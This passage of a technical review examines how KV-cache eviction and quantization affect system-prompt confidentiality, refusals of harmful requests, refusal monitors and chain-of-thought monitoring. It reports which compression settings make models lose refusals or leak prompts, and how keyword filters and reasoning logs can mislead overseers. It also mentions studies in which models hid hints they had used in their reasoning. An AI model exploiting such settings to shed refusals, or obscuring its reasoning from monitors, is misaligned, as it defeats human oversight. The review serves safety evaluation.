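| SnapKV | 0.051 | 0.124 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
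| TOVA | 0.028 | 0.070 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| H2O | 0.020 | 0.114 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| Key norm | 0.001 | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.014 |

Reducing leakage by 0.44 with no change in task accuracy would give an improvement of 0.22. The paper's description of the gains as consistent across the board is fair for StreamingLLM and SnapKV, but in five of the twenty cases the reported uncertainty is larger than the gain. When the researchers extended the average to include settings that kept up to 90 percent of the cache, equal division made Qwen2.5 slightly worse under key-norm scoring.

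For SnapKV, H2O and TOVA, the researchers combined equal division with a second change, scoring each token only by the attention it received from within its own instruction. The gains for these three rules, unlike those for StreamingLLM and key-norm scoring, therefore don't show the effect of equal division alone.

Chen and colleagues also tried partial corrections with StreamingLLM. For each setting, they counted how often no other setting did better on both task accuracy and leakage. This was true of the unmodified rule in 45 percent of cases and of fully equal shares in 75 percent.

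Both repairs require the server to have the start and end positions of each instruction. An operator can mark these in advance in a fixed system prompt, but a conversation that grows turn by turn is harder to divide. The experiments didn't test eviction during generation.

The prompts were also so short that the 13 protected words alone would have exceeded the budget if less than 30 percent of the entries had been kept. A server would save little memory by compressing prompts of this size. Chen and colleagues argue that system prompts are natural targets for compression because so many requests reuse them, but requests with the same opening can share one copy of its entries, so the saving per user would be small. Chen and colleagues ran their tests with KVPress, a software library for testing compression methods, and don't report that any provider compresses system prompts this way.

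### When the ends of the prompt go missing

In *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need*, Garcia (2026) describes a much more general failure. He asked models questions about documents, using prompts of up to 1,920 tokens. After the model had processed the whole prompt, the software cut the cache to a fixed number of entries, then evicted again after every eight tokens of the answer. He compared seven eviction rules, including evicting the least recently used token and evicting at random.

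The table shows results for Qwen2.5 3B on 162 questions with a cache of 256 entries, about 13 percent of the full cache. The score, F1, measures word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, from 0 to 1. With the full cache, the model scored 0.315.

| Eviction rule | Without protection | With both ends protected |
|---|---|---|
| Least recently used | 0.011 | 0.282 |
| H2O | 0.038 | 0.290 |
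| SnapKV | 0.038 | 0.290 |
| StreamingLLM | 0.027 | 0.184 |
| Ada-KV | 0.005 | 0.290 |
| QUEST | 0.008 | 0.290 |
| Random | 0.027 | 0.250 |

Protection reserves 10 percent of the cache entries for the start of the prompt and 10 percent for its end, here 26 tokens each. Without it, the model repeated itself in loops. Under the least-recently-used rule, 95.3 percent of the four-token sequences in its answers were repetitions, compared with 0.1 percent with protection. On seven models of 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, protection recovered between 69 and 90 percent of the full-cache score.

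(Four of the protected scores are identical because this model has only two KV heads per layer, and Garcia's simplified versions of these rules ended up evicting the same tokens. On models with more KV heads the rules chose different tokens, but their scores remained close.)

Garcia attributes the collapse to what the two ends contain. The first 26 tokens include the attention sink and a short system instruction, and the last 26 include the end of the question and the marker that opens the assistant's turn. He inferred this from the layout of the prompts and didn't record which tokens each rule deleted.

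Chen and colleagues saw no comparable collapse on the task instructions, probably because they compressed only the system prompt and left the user's message and the final markers intact. Garcia's simplified H2O also differs from the original, which reserves half of its budget for recent tokens. He found that the published code of H2O, SnapKV, Ada-KV and QUEST keeps a window of recent tokens but doesn't protect the first tokens by position. When the server compresses the prompt, a recent window would normally cover the end of it. He therefore goes too far in concluding that the published code shares the weakness, especially because his main comparison tests closer reproductions of H2O and SnapKV only with protection added.

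The StreamingLLM result is also hard to explain by the loss of the prompt's ends. StreamingLLM already keeps the first four tokens, and because the answers had at most 128 tokens, its window never moved past the end of the prompt. Yet protecting 22 more tokens at the start raised the score from 0.027 to 0.184. Either those tokens matter a great deal or something else in the software contributed, such as position numbering, which made H2O loop in Kolawole and Smith's experiments.

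Garcia is right that a rule's results depend heavily on which tokens the software exempts from eviction. Kolawole and Smith make the same point about published H2O scores on written reasoning. In their comparison, H2O always kept the attention sinks and a window of recent tokens, while RaaS and their own rules always kept the entire prompt. If a server exempts the whole prompt, it can't evict an instruction in the prompt, but it can still evict the model's earlier reasoning.

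Protecting 26 tokens at each end also wouldn't save a longer instruction, such as the 56-word confidentiality instruction from Chen and colleagues' study. A model with both ends protected could write fluent, relevant answers and still be unable to attend to most of its system prompt.

With both ends protected, the random rule kept 79 percent of the full-cache score, even though it had deleted most of the document without regard to content. The model had processed the document and the question together before any eviction, so the entries for the last words of the question may have contained much of what it needed to answer. It may also have known some answers from training. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model could still attend to the passage that supports it.

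Protection was less effective on very long inputs. Garcia had Qwen3 4B retrieve a fact from 64,000 tokens of text while keeping 4,096 cache entries. The least-recently-used rule reached 39.8 percent of the full-cache score with protection and 34.7 percent without it. H2O reached 7.8 percent with protection and zero without it. The choice of rule mattered more than protection in this test, contrary to the paper's title. Garcia says his set-up differs from how production systems manage their caches.

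### Harmful requests

Training also teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, even when the prompt doesn't tell it to. *AnchorKV* tests whether eviction weakens these refusals in Llama 3.1 8B. The eviction method is FastKV, which processes every token in roughly the first half of the layers and passes only a selected share, here 25 percent, to the remaining layers.

The requests were harmful and adversarially worded. In one test, the share of requests that the model didn't refuse rose from 44.0 percent with the full cache to 50.6 percent with FastKV. In another, it rose from 29.9 to 63.2 percent. Both results are averages over ten random seeds.

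According to the paper, FastKV drops the tokens that reveal the harm, so the later layers have too little evidence to trigger a refusal. The repair averages the keys of harmful prompts and of harmless prompts separately in one layer, and takes the difference between the two averages as a direction. It then lowers the retention score of any token whose key points along that direction. At the best setting, the share of requests not refused fell from 68 to 13 percent, though this comparison used only one seed. The average score on 16 long-document tasks fell from 47.6 to 46.6. With a penalty thirty times stronger, 78 percent of requests were not refused, which is worse than with no repair.

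This repair fits poorly with the explanation because it makes the server more likely to evict tokens associated with harm. If losing those tokens had caused the model to comply, losing more of them should have increased compliance. Perhaps the model refused more often because the remaining tokens no longer made the user's request clear.

The scoring makes the results harder to interpret because the researchers counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, which would include garbled or irrelevant text. The paper mentions formulaic replies under eviction, such as lists of mental-health resources. The results show that eviction changed how often the model refused, but they don't establish which part of the request it could no longer attend to.

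### Missing text or a damaged model

When a model breaks an instruction under eviction, it may have been unable to attend to the instruction. But eviction may also have damaged the model's general abilities, or the model might have broken the instruction even with a full cache.

Only a comparison with the full cache can rule out this last possibility. Chen and colleagues repeated their leakage test with longer prompts and a more forceful confidentiality instruction. With prompts of 1,000 to 2,000 words, the results resembled the earlier ones. With 3,000 to 4,000 words, the model leaked its instructions even when nothing had been evicted. Garcia found something similar. Under the least-recently-used rule, 78 answers scored below 0.10 despite protection, and 83 percent of them also scored zero with the full cache.

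General damage is often visible in the transcript. Garcia's unprotected models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, whatever the question. The models that leaked their system prompts could still carry out the task in those prompts, so general damage is a less likely explanation for the leaks.

However, Chen and colleagues tested the two abilities with separate messages, and refusing a direct request may be more fragile than following a format rule. An instruction's position mattered as well as its difficulty, because the task instruction failed quickly when it came first. If fragility were the only cause, the confidentiality instruction should have failed first in either order. An effect of position is what one would expect if the eviction rule decides which text survives.

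The most direct evidence that the missing entries at least partly caused the leakage comes from protecting 13 particular words from eviction. The server deleted the same number of entries with and without this protection, so the general damage should have been about the same, but protecting the words still reduced leakage, by a lot under StreamingLLM. This doesn't prove that the protection restored the whole instruction, because the protected words included the exact refusal sentence and the model may have just repeated it.

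The leaks show that whatever information about the confidentiality instruction survived eviction was often too little to make the model keep the text secret. They don't prove that all of it was gone, since most rules kept some of the instruction's own tokens and the task instruction's entries could have held traces of it.

These results are all averages over many prompts. To explain a single response, an investigator could first run the transcript with a full cache. If the model then followed the instruction, the investigator could reproduce the original eviction but restore that instruction's entries and remove an equal number of others. A change in the answer would suggest that the missing entries mattered, and repeating the test several times would help distinguish their effect from chance differences between runs. Reproducing the eviction would require a record of which entries were deleted,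 which an ordinary transcript doesn't include.

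## Controlled experiments on refusals lost to quantization

A quantized cache still holds an entry for every token of the prompt, so if quantization makes a model stop refusing harmful requests, missing text can't be the reason. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, looked for this loss of refusals in eleven open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They rounded only the keys and values and left the weights unchanged.

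The study has 1,894 prompts, and its main test is AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. Each model answered the requests with a 16-bit cache and then with 8-, 4-, 3- and 2-bit caches. The models had no system prompt and always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling didn't cause the differences between answers. WildGuard, a model trained for this task, then labelled each answer as a refusal or as compliance.

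The flip rate is the share of requests refused under the full-precision cache that the model complies with under the quantized one. With a 16-bit cache, for example, Mistral 7B refused 328 of the 520 requests. With a 4-bit cache, it complied with 50 of those, a flip rate of 15.2 percent.

Two people also labelled 200 of the answers without knowing which model or cache had produced them, and WildGuard matched their final labels on 94 percent. The labellers counted garbled answers as refusals, so a model with a low flip rate may still not work properly.

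### Large differences between models

The table gives flip rates on AdvBench in percent for eight of the eleven models.

| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.2 | 90.3 | 80.6 | 80.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.7 | 15.2 | 17.1 | 80.2 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 1.3 | 5.4 | 20.1 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0 | 3.7 | 51.6 | 85.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 91.8 |
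| Mistral Small 24B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 98.4 |

At 8 bits the models kept nearly all their refusals, and at 2 bits every model lost at least half. In between, models of similar size behaved very differently. Qwen2.5 7B lost most of its refusals at 4 bits, while Gemma 2 9B kept almost all of them at 3 bits but lost 91.8 percent at 2. The two larger models in the table lost few refusals at 3 and 4 bits.

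AdvBench requests are blunt, and most of these models refuse nearly all of them. The models refused less often to begin with on HarmBench, a second set of 320 harmful requests, and they often lost a larger share of those refusals at 4 bits. Mistral 7B lost 20.2 percent and DeepSeek lost 13.3 percent. At 3 bits, Qwen2.5 72B lost 14.5 percent of its HarmBench refusals.

These figures come from a simple quantizer that gives each token its own scale, which Liu and colleagues had found to be the wrong choice for keys. When Xu and colleagues used KIVI's arrangement, which gives each key channel its own scale, Qwen2.5 7B lost 13.8 percent of its refusals at 4 bits instead of 90.3 percent, and Gemma lost 2.9 percent at 2 bits instead of 91.8 percent. The largest losses therefore reflect the simple quantizer more than low-bit caches in general. But even with KIVI's arrangement, Qwen2.5 7B lost 62.1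 percent at 2 bits and Mistral 7B lost 46.3 percent.

### Does perplexity reveal the loss?

Xu and colleagues call the collapse silent. Operators commonly judge a compressed cache by perplexity, which averages over every token of ordinary text. A refusal may depend on a few tokens at the start of an answer, so a model could in principle lose its refusals while its perplexity stays low.

Their own measurements support this only in part. Besides the flip rate, the next table shows the share of all AdvBench requests that the model refused and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. It gives both values first with a 16-bit cache and then with the quantized one.

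| Model and cache | Flip rate | All refusals | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4 bits | 90.3% | 99.0% → 10.0% | 6.52 → 44,985 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 2 bits | 91.8% | 99.0% → 8.1% | 7.73 → 2,589 |
| DeepSeek 7B, 3 bits | 51.6% | 93.8% → 47.7% | 6.86 → 62.1 |
| Yi-1.5 9B, 3 bits | 20.1% | 91.9% → 74.6% | 5.30 → 6.66 |
| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | 15.2% | 63.1% → 61.9% | 5.22 → 5.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3 bits | 1.7% | 93.1% → 96.3% | 6.43 → 31.0 |
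| Gemma 2 9B, 3 bits | 0.8% | 99.0% → 98.3% | 7.73 → 11.7 |

The three largest losses were easy to notice. Qwen's perplexity was already 1,803 at 6 bits, about 277 times its normal value. (The paper's text calls this a 1,803-fold increase, but its table shows that 1,803 is the perplexity itself.) Qwen also did poorly on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows format instructions that a program can check. It passed only 16.8 percent of the prompts at 6 bits, compared with 69.5 percent at full precision.

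Qwen's XSTest results also show a general breakdown, not just a loss of refusals, although many of its harmful answers were apparently usable, since the human labels gave a similar flip rate on AdvBench. XSTest includes safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, and WildGuard labelled 97.2 percent of Qwen's answers to them as refusals when Qwen used a 4-bit cache, up from 4.8 percent. Qwen also complied with 60.4 percent of the test's unsafe questions that it had previously refused.

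Mistral 7B at 4 bits is better evidence for a silent change, since its perplexity rose by only 3 percent and it didn't start refusing safe questions. But quantization changed which requests Mistral refused while hardly changing how many. At 4 bits it lost 50 refusals, yet its total fell only from 328 to 322, so it must have started refusing 44 requests it had previously answered. The flip rate counts only changes from refusal to compliance, so the paper's statement that Mistral "loses 15.2% of its refusals" leaves out these new refusals. At 3 bits the flip rate was 17.1 percent, but Mistral refused slightly more requests than at full precision.

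Yi-1.5 9B at 3 bits is the clearest case of a selective loss. It lost 96 refusals and gained only 6, while its rate of refusing safe questions stayed at 2.0 percent. Its perplexity rose by 26 percent, so an operator who compared it with the 16-bit figure would probably notice the change.

The operator couldn't tell from perplexity whether the refusals were intact. At 3 bits, Gemma's perplexity rose by 52 percent and Llama's rose nearly fivefold, yet both models kept almost all their refusals. A limit on the increase strict enough to reject Yi would also reject these two, and Mistral would still pass unless the limit were below 3 percent. Llama's result may be partly due to garbled answers being counted as refusals, since at 3 bits it also refused 30.4 percent of the safe questions, up from 7.6 percent. Perplexity can reveal a broken cache, but it can't replace testing refusals with the cache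 settings the operator will use.

Passing a refusal test also doesn't show that a model with a quantized cache still follows other instructions as well. At 8 bits, Qwen2.5 7B lost only 0.2 percent of its AdvBench refusals, but its score on format instructions had already dropped from 69.5 to 59.9 percent.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them, would expose the failure. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5 7B stopped refusing altogether. The researchers say the acceptance rate did not reveal this, but it fell from 38.8 to 23.5 percent, and output slowed from 25.3 to 17.0 tokens per second. An operator who knew the normal figures could have noticed the change. At 3 bits the model also stopped refusing, but the acceptance rate was 43.4 percent and the speed was nearly normal, so neither measure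 is a reliable warning.

### Refusals and outlier channels

Earlier research found that refusal depends on a small number of directions in a model's internal activations. Xu and colleagues argue that the benefit of giving each channel its own scale depends on whether the channels that carry this information are also the outlier channels. If their values are small, an outlier that shares their scale can flatten them, as the 12.0 in the toy key flattened the three numbers beside it, and separate scales should restore the refusals. If they are the outliers, the shared scale already suits them, and separate scales should help very little.

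To find out which case applies, the researchers first quantize one layer at a time to 3 bits, leave the others exact, and look for the layer that causes the most flips. In that layer they compare a single scale for the whole layer with a separate scale for each channel. The result is a number they call Per-Channel Reduction, or PCR:

PCR = 1 − (flip rate with a scale per channel) / (flip rate with one scale for the layer)

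In Qwen2.5 7B, the first layer caused the most damage. On the researchers' own small set of prompts, a single scale flipped 33 of 48 refusals and separate scales flipped 15. PCR is therefore 1 − 15/33, or 54.5 percent.

The squared rounding error is proportional to the square of the range that a scale covers. If the explanation is right and the refusal-related channels have a tenth of the range of the largest channel, separate scales should remove 99 percent of their squared error.

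The researchers recommend finer scales when PCR is above 70 percent, full precision for the most damaging layers when it is below 30 percent, and a mixture of the two in between. They also count how many layers cause substantial damage on their own, because repairing one layer does little if the problem is spread over many. According to the paper, the diagnostic identified the right kind of repair for all nine main models and for one model from another family.

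That record is weaker than it sounds. No model had a PCR below 30 percent, so the case in which refusals are encoded in the outlier channels remains hypothetical. Gemma's score of 100 percent is based on only three flipped answers. Yi's PCR of 50 percent should have meant keeping at least one layer at full precision, but the paper lists only finer scales as its repair.

Qwen's PCR also depends on the prompts. It was 54.5 percent on the small set but 74.2 percent on AdvBench, where only two layers caused substantial damage by themselves. Under the researchers' rule, the AdvBench result calls for finer scales, but finer scales failed badly on this model.

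Other tests do support the idea that the location of the error matters. In Qwen's first layer, rounding the largest 5 percent of channels flipped 16.1 percent of refusals on AdvBench, while rounding a random 5 percent flipped none. Rounding the smaller half of the channels also flipped none, but rounding everything except the largest 5 percent flipped 75.1 percent. Most of the sensitive channels in this layer therefore seem to be of intermediate size, which complicates the explanation that the damage falls on small channels next to outliers. KIVI provides further evidence that location matters, because at 4 bits it preserved far more refusals than the simple quantizer despite a larger squared error in Qwen's cache (0.78 against 0.59).

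The researchers also measured the rounding error along a refusal direction, computed from the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The error along this direction was 8.2 times as large in Qwen as in Mistral. But Qwen's total error was 4.5 times Mistral's, so most of the difference came from Qwen having more error overall.

The paper's abstract also states that refusal-related features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding noise than the rest of the model's activations. The derivation shows only that if these features carry a hundredth of the average signal strength per dimension, the same noise is a hundred times worse for them. The researchers assumed, rather than measured, strengths of a hundredth to a thousandth because these would explain the results.

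### Keys do most of the damage

Xu and colleagues rounded either only the keys or only the values to separate their effects. The table shows flip rates on AdvBench in percent.

| Model and cache | Keys only | Values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4 bits | 92.2 | 0.6 | 90.3 |
| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | 11.6 | 8.8 | 15.2 |
| Yi-1.5 9B, 3 bits | 19.2 | 5.6 | 20.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B, 3 bits | 27.3 | 4.7 | 51.6 |

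Qwen's loss of refusals came almost entirely from quantizing its keys, which fits the general reasons for giving keys more bits than values. In Mistral, however, quantizing the values alone also did considerable damage, and in DeepSeek quantizing both did far more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

The paper reports that keys account for 76 to 102 percent of the damage at 4 bits in eight of nine models. Three of those eight had almost no damage to attribute, since rounding both keys and values caused four flips in Llama, one in Gemma and none in Mistral Small.

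At 3 bits, Llama produced 18 flips with only its keys rounded, but 8 when its values were rounded too. For 16 requests that it answered only when the values were left intact, those answers averaged 1,137 characters of fluent text. Rounding the values as well cut the average to 76 characters and made the text much less coherent, and WildGuard labelled these responses as refusals. Further damage can therefore make a model look safer on this measure, and some flip rates at very low precision probably understate how many refusals the model had lost.

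### Repairs and their cost

The repairs need no retraining. One keeps some layers at 16 bits, and the other gives each group of 64 channels its own scale. The table compares flip rates on AdvBench in percent.

| Model and cache | No repair | First two layers at 16 bits | Groups of 64 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4 bits | 90.3 | 1.9 | 88.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 2 bits | 92.0 | 79.2 | 2.7 |
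| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | 15.2 | 10.4 | 7.3 |

Each repair nearly solved the problem for one model and did little for the other, so an operator can't just copy a setting that worked on another model. Choosing which layers to protect by how much attention they receive didn't work either. It left Qwen's flip rate at 88.9 percent because it missed the first layer.

Xu and colleagues report that the repair takes 7 percent more memory for Qwen and about 3 percent more for Gemma than a cache with the same number of bits throughout. Both figures look too low. The repair protects 2 of Qwen's 28 layers, which is 7 percent of the layers, but storing those two at 16 bits instead of 4 makes the whole cache about 21 percent larger. For Gemma, a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit zero point for every 64 numbers add half a bit per number, which is 3 percent of a 16-bit cache but 25 percent of a 2-bit one. These increases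 are still reasonable for restoring the refusals. The repair for Phi-3.5-mini is harder to justify, since it keeps 15 of 32 layers at 16 bits and would make a 3-bit cache about three times as large.

### FP8 caches in vLLM

Most of these experiments simulate a quantized cache by rounding each key and value and converting it straight back to 16 bits. To check the effect in real serving software, Xu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5 7B using the FP8 cache options in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. With a 16-bit cache, the model refused 99 of the 100 AdvBench requests they used.

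The e5m2 format flipped 30 of the 99 refusals (30.3 percent), and the more precise e4m3 flipped 7 (7.1 percent). The simulated 8-bit cache, with evenly spaced levels and a scale for each token, had flipped only 0.2 percent. The sample is small, but even the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for e4m3 (3.5 to 13.9 percent) is well above the simulated figure. An operator who read that 8 bits are safe and then switched on an FP8 cache could therefore get a noticeably less cautious model.

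The researchers tested only this model in vLLM, and it was the most fragile of the eleven. The Qwen2 reasoning model in *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding* also broke down with an FP8 cache in every layer, which is some independent evidence of this weakness. The breakdown also suggests that part of what happened in vLLM was general damage, and counting refusals can't distinguish that from a specific loss of caution.

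The simulation may exaggerate the effect for some servers. All 465 of Qwen's lost refusals at 4 bits differed from the 16-bit answer at the first token. The model computes that token as it finishes processing the prompt, so the rounding must have affected how it processed the prompt. A server that rounds only the stored copies, as KIVI does, would produce the same first token as with a 16-bit cache. Later tokens could still differ, but a model that has begun with "I'm sorry" is less likely to comply.

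Longer inputs didn't systematically increase the loss of refusals. With 512 to 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia text before the harmful request, Qwen lost 91 to 100 percent of its refusals at 4 bits and Mistral lost 1.5 to 13.8 percent.

It is less clear how far the results extend to other models. The study tested no models newer than January 2025, and research on quantized weights, a different kind of compression, is mixed. *HarmLevelBench* (2024) found that some attacks worked better on quantized models, but that quantization generally made models more resistant to attacks developed on other models. Xu and colleagues, however, cite a 2025 study, *Q-resafe*, that found consistent losses of safety across 66 quantized variants.

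### The same prompt, a different answer

A developer might test Mistral 7B with a 16-bit cache and publish its refusal rate on AdvBench, and an operator might then serve the same weights with a 4-bit cache. The published rate of 63.1 percent would still be a good estimate, since the served model refuses 61.9 percent of the requests. But for 94 of the 520 requests, the served model refuses where the tested model complied, or complies where it refused, and the developer can't tell from the original test which requests those are.

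For each of these 94 requests, the two transcripts would contain the same prompt, and the cache would hold every prompt token both times. An auditor who found a harmful answer in the log might blame clever wording or a gap in the model's training, although the tested model would have refused the same prompt.

A full-cache replay, which reruns the logged prompt with an uncompressed cache, would in such a case produce a refusal where the log has an answer. In Mistral's lost refusals, the full-cache and quantized outputs typically began with the same few words and diverged at the sixth token in the median case. The auditor would still have to rule out other causes, such as different weights or a hidden system message, before blaming the cache. If the model also complied in the replay, the quantized cache would be an unlikely explanation for the harmful answer.

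## Experiments on refusal monitors and written reasoning

Operators can't read every transcript, so they use automated monitors to find the ones that need attention. Many monitors read only the model's output. Cache eviction can affect their results without making the model more harmful, because it can change how the model words a refusal as well as whether it refuses.

### Keyword filters and classifiers disagree

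Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, tested this with 200 harmful requests. (Chen, Geh and colleagues, who studied leaking system prompts, are a different group.) Each prompt contained safety instructions, then 2,048 tokens of harmless filler, then the request. The filler stands in for the retrieved documents or earlier turns that often separate an operator's instructions from the latest message.

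Qwen2.5 3B answered every prompt once with the full cache and once with 30 percent of it. The eviction rule kept the first four tokens and the most recent ones, essentially as StreamingLLM does. Several monitors then scored the same answers.

A keyword filter for standard refusal phrases counted 98.0 percent of the answers as refusals with the full cache and 80.5 percent after eviction. The rate from HarmBench's classifier hardly changed, going from 99.0 to 99.5 percent. The rate from a third judge, a small Llama model with a similar task, went from 95.0 to 95.5 percent. Accuracy on 100 mathematics questions was 50 percent with and without eviction.

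An operator relying on the keyword filter would think the model's failures to refuse had risen from 4 to 39. According to the classifier, the model had given harmful help once. Chen and colleagues call most of the disputed answers soft refusals, in which the model declined to help without using the usual phrases.

The gap between the two monitors depended heavily on the setting. The table gives the change in the refusal rate, in percentage points, when the server kept 30 percent of the cache.

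| Setting | Keyword filter | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | −17.5 | +0.5 |
| No system prompt | −20.0 | −2.0 |
| 512 tokens of filler | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| No filler | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| SnapKV instead of the StreamingLLM-like rule | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Official HarmBench requests | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit weights | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit weights | −57.0 | 0.0 |

Losing the safety instructions can't fully explain the drop in the keyword rate, because the rate fell just as far in a test that had no safety instructions. The deleted entries in that test were nearly all filler. The window of recent tokens was several hundred tokens long and would normally have covered the whole request, so the model could still attend to what the user was asking for, which probably explains why it kept declining to help.

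The start of the context mattered somewhat. Protecting the first 64 tokens instead of the first four raised the keyword rate from 80.5 to 87.5 percent, and protecting 128 brought no further gain. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to "cache pressure" on early tokens and refusal style, but this only describes the conditions for the change and doesn't really explain it.

The official HarmBench requests are an exception to these reassuring results, because the classifier's refusal rate on them fell from 97.0 to 92.5 percent, or nine more harmful answers out of 200. The p-value of 0.035 is weak evidence after so many comparisons, but an operator couldn't dismiss this drop as a change of wording.

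### Soft refusals or incoherent text

The HarmBench classifier detects answers that carry out the harmful request. Chen and colleagues count everything else as a refusal, so garbled text could have kept the refusal rate high, as it sometimes did in Xu and colleagues' quantization tests. The Llama judge has the same weakness because it also detects compliance.

The unchanged mathematics score is limited evidence against this, because a model that can't write a coherent paragraph can still answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter.

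Human labels are better evidence. A person read 56 answers on which the keyword filter and the classifier disagreed, and agreed with the classifier on 53. The person and the classifier both labelled 51 of the 56 as refusals, which the filter had missed. A second person labelled 30 of the answers and agreed with the first on 28.

However, the labellers could choose only between refusal and non-refusal, so they had to label any garbled answer as one or the other. A person would probably have noticed if most of the answers had been gibberish, and the researchers describe the answers as ordinary non-assistance. But they published no counts of incoherent answers and withheld the answers themselves to prevent misuse.

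It is also unclear which experiments the 56 answers came from. The refusal rates imply at most 46 disagreements in the main test, so some must have come from other runs. The Llama run produced 122 disagreements, so the human labels can't have covered them all. Incoherence would matter most in that run, because the keyword refusal rate fell from 96 to 39 percent while the classifier's stayed at 100. A third label for incoherent answers would settle the question.

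### Why overseers read the reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and overseers read it to find mistakes or bad intentions that the answer might not reveal. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that this can work because a transformer doing a sufficiently hard task has to use its written reasoning as working memory, so at least some of the important steps must appear as text. They also warned that later training methods could make the reasoning less informative.

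Even with a full cache, a model's written reasoning doesn't always show how it reached its answer. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (Ai, He and Guo, 2026) cites several studies, including one by Anthropic researchers in 2025, in which models left out a hint they had used or justified an answer they had reached for other reasons.

Once the server evicts an earlier step's entries from the cache, the model can no longer use that step as working memory, but the step stays in the log.

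Suppose a model is choosing a night for database maintenance. The server keeps the prompt and the 1,000 most recent tokens.

- At token 500, the model writes: "The backup runs on Tuesday night, so Tuesday is out."
- At about token 1,500, this sentence leaves the window and the server deletes its entries.
- At token 2,400, the model writes: "Traffic is lowest on Tuesday night, so I'll schedule it for Tuesday."

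In the log, the model rules out Tuesday and then chooses it anyway. With a full cache, this would mean the model had overlooked or disregarded its own conclusion. Here, it may have been unable to attend to the sentence stating that conclusion. The server's error signals might not reveal this, since they tend to miss the loss of single facts.

Surviving entries might still hold traces of the sentence. If the model had written "so it's Wednesday or Thursday" at token 1,900, that restatement would still be in the cache, and missing text would be a much weaker explanation.

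### Repeated work and endless reasoning

A reasoning model with a small cache may never finish its answer. Kolawole and Smith divided the errors on 495 competition mathematics problems into attempts that stopped with a wrong answer and attempts that reached the 8,192-token limit. The table shows the counts for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model with 1,024 cache entries.

| Cache | All errors | Reached the length limit | Finished with a wrong answer |
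|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 104 | 55 | 49 |
| EpiKV | 123 | 73 | 50 |
| RaaS | 149 | 99 | 50 |
| H2O | 172 | 124 | 48 |
| ThinKV | 344 | 191 | 153 |

EpiKV, the researchers' own method, always keeps the prompt and the 128 most recent tokens. It ranks the other tokens by how much the model's latest queries attend to them, and divides the budget between stretches of text so that no single stretch uses all of it. Under EpiKV, the Qwen model solved 75.2 percent of the problems with 1,024 entries and 66.1 percent with 512, compared with 79.0 percent with the full cache. A Llama reasoning model did about as well under EpiKV with 1,024 entries as with its full cache (70.3 against 69.9 percent).

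Under EpiKV, RaaS and H2O, all or nearly all of the Qwen model's extra errors were attempts that never finished. Doubling the length limit, which was tested on two versions of EpiKV, made no clear difference to accuracy, and most attempts that had reached the shorter limit also reached the longer one, so more time would rarely have helped. ThinKV, which classifies stretches of reasoning and keeps fewer tokens from some kinds than from others, differed in that it also tripled the number of finished wrong answers. Those would be harder for an overseer to recognise as cache damage, because the log would contain a complete attempt with a mistake in it.

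*AbridgeKV* (2026) measured how much longer a model's output becomes under R-KV, an eviction rule for reasoning models that avoids keeping several near-identical keys. With 4,096 cache entries, the model wrote 40 percent more tokens than with a full cache, and 32 percent of its attempts reached the length limit. With 2,048 entries, it wrote 69 percent more, and 56 percent reached the limit. The smaller cache saved memory per token, but the model took longer to finish a problem. With 4,096 entries, R-KV's accuracy was within the margin of error of that of the paper's own compression method, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the extra output.

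Researchers disagree about what starts the loops. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes them to the deletion of a few entries with unusually large values. Kolawole and Smith protected such entries and found no change in loops or accuracy. In their experiments, keeping the tokens that the latest queries attended to helped. When they instead filled spare cache space using a score fixed when each token was written, the model usually looped more. Their H2O runs showed that renumbering the positions of the surviving tokens can also cause loops.

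Loops are easy to see in a log, although they don't prove that eviction occurred. *AvoKV-E* (2026) describes milder loops, in which a model goes back over work it has already finished. An overseer might take this for confusion or deliberate stalling.

### When eviction helps

Evicting tokens sometimes improves a model's answers. In *Cache What Lasts*, Bui, Sharma and colleagues report that their learned eviction rule did better than the full cache in some settings. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Make Each Token Count*. In a long context, many irrelevant tokens can have attention scores close to those of the useful ones, and although each gets only a little attention, together they can receive most of it.

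The paper gives a lower limit for this loss. If there are n useful tokens and k distractors, and no distractor's score is more than Δ below the highest useful score, the share of attention that goes to distractors is at least

r / (1 + r), where r = e^(−Δ) · k/n

With one useful token, 20 distractors and Δ = 1, r is about 7.4, so the distractors get at least 88 percent of the attention. If they get exactly 88 percent and a server deletes distractors that account for half of that, the useful token's share rises from 12 to about 21 percent.

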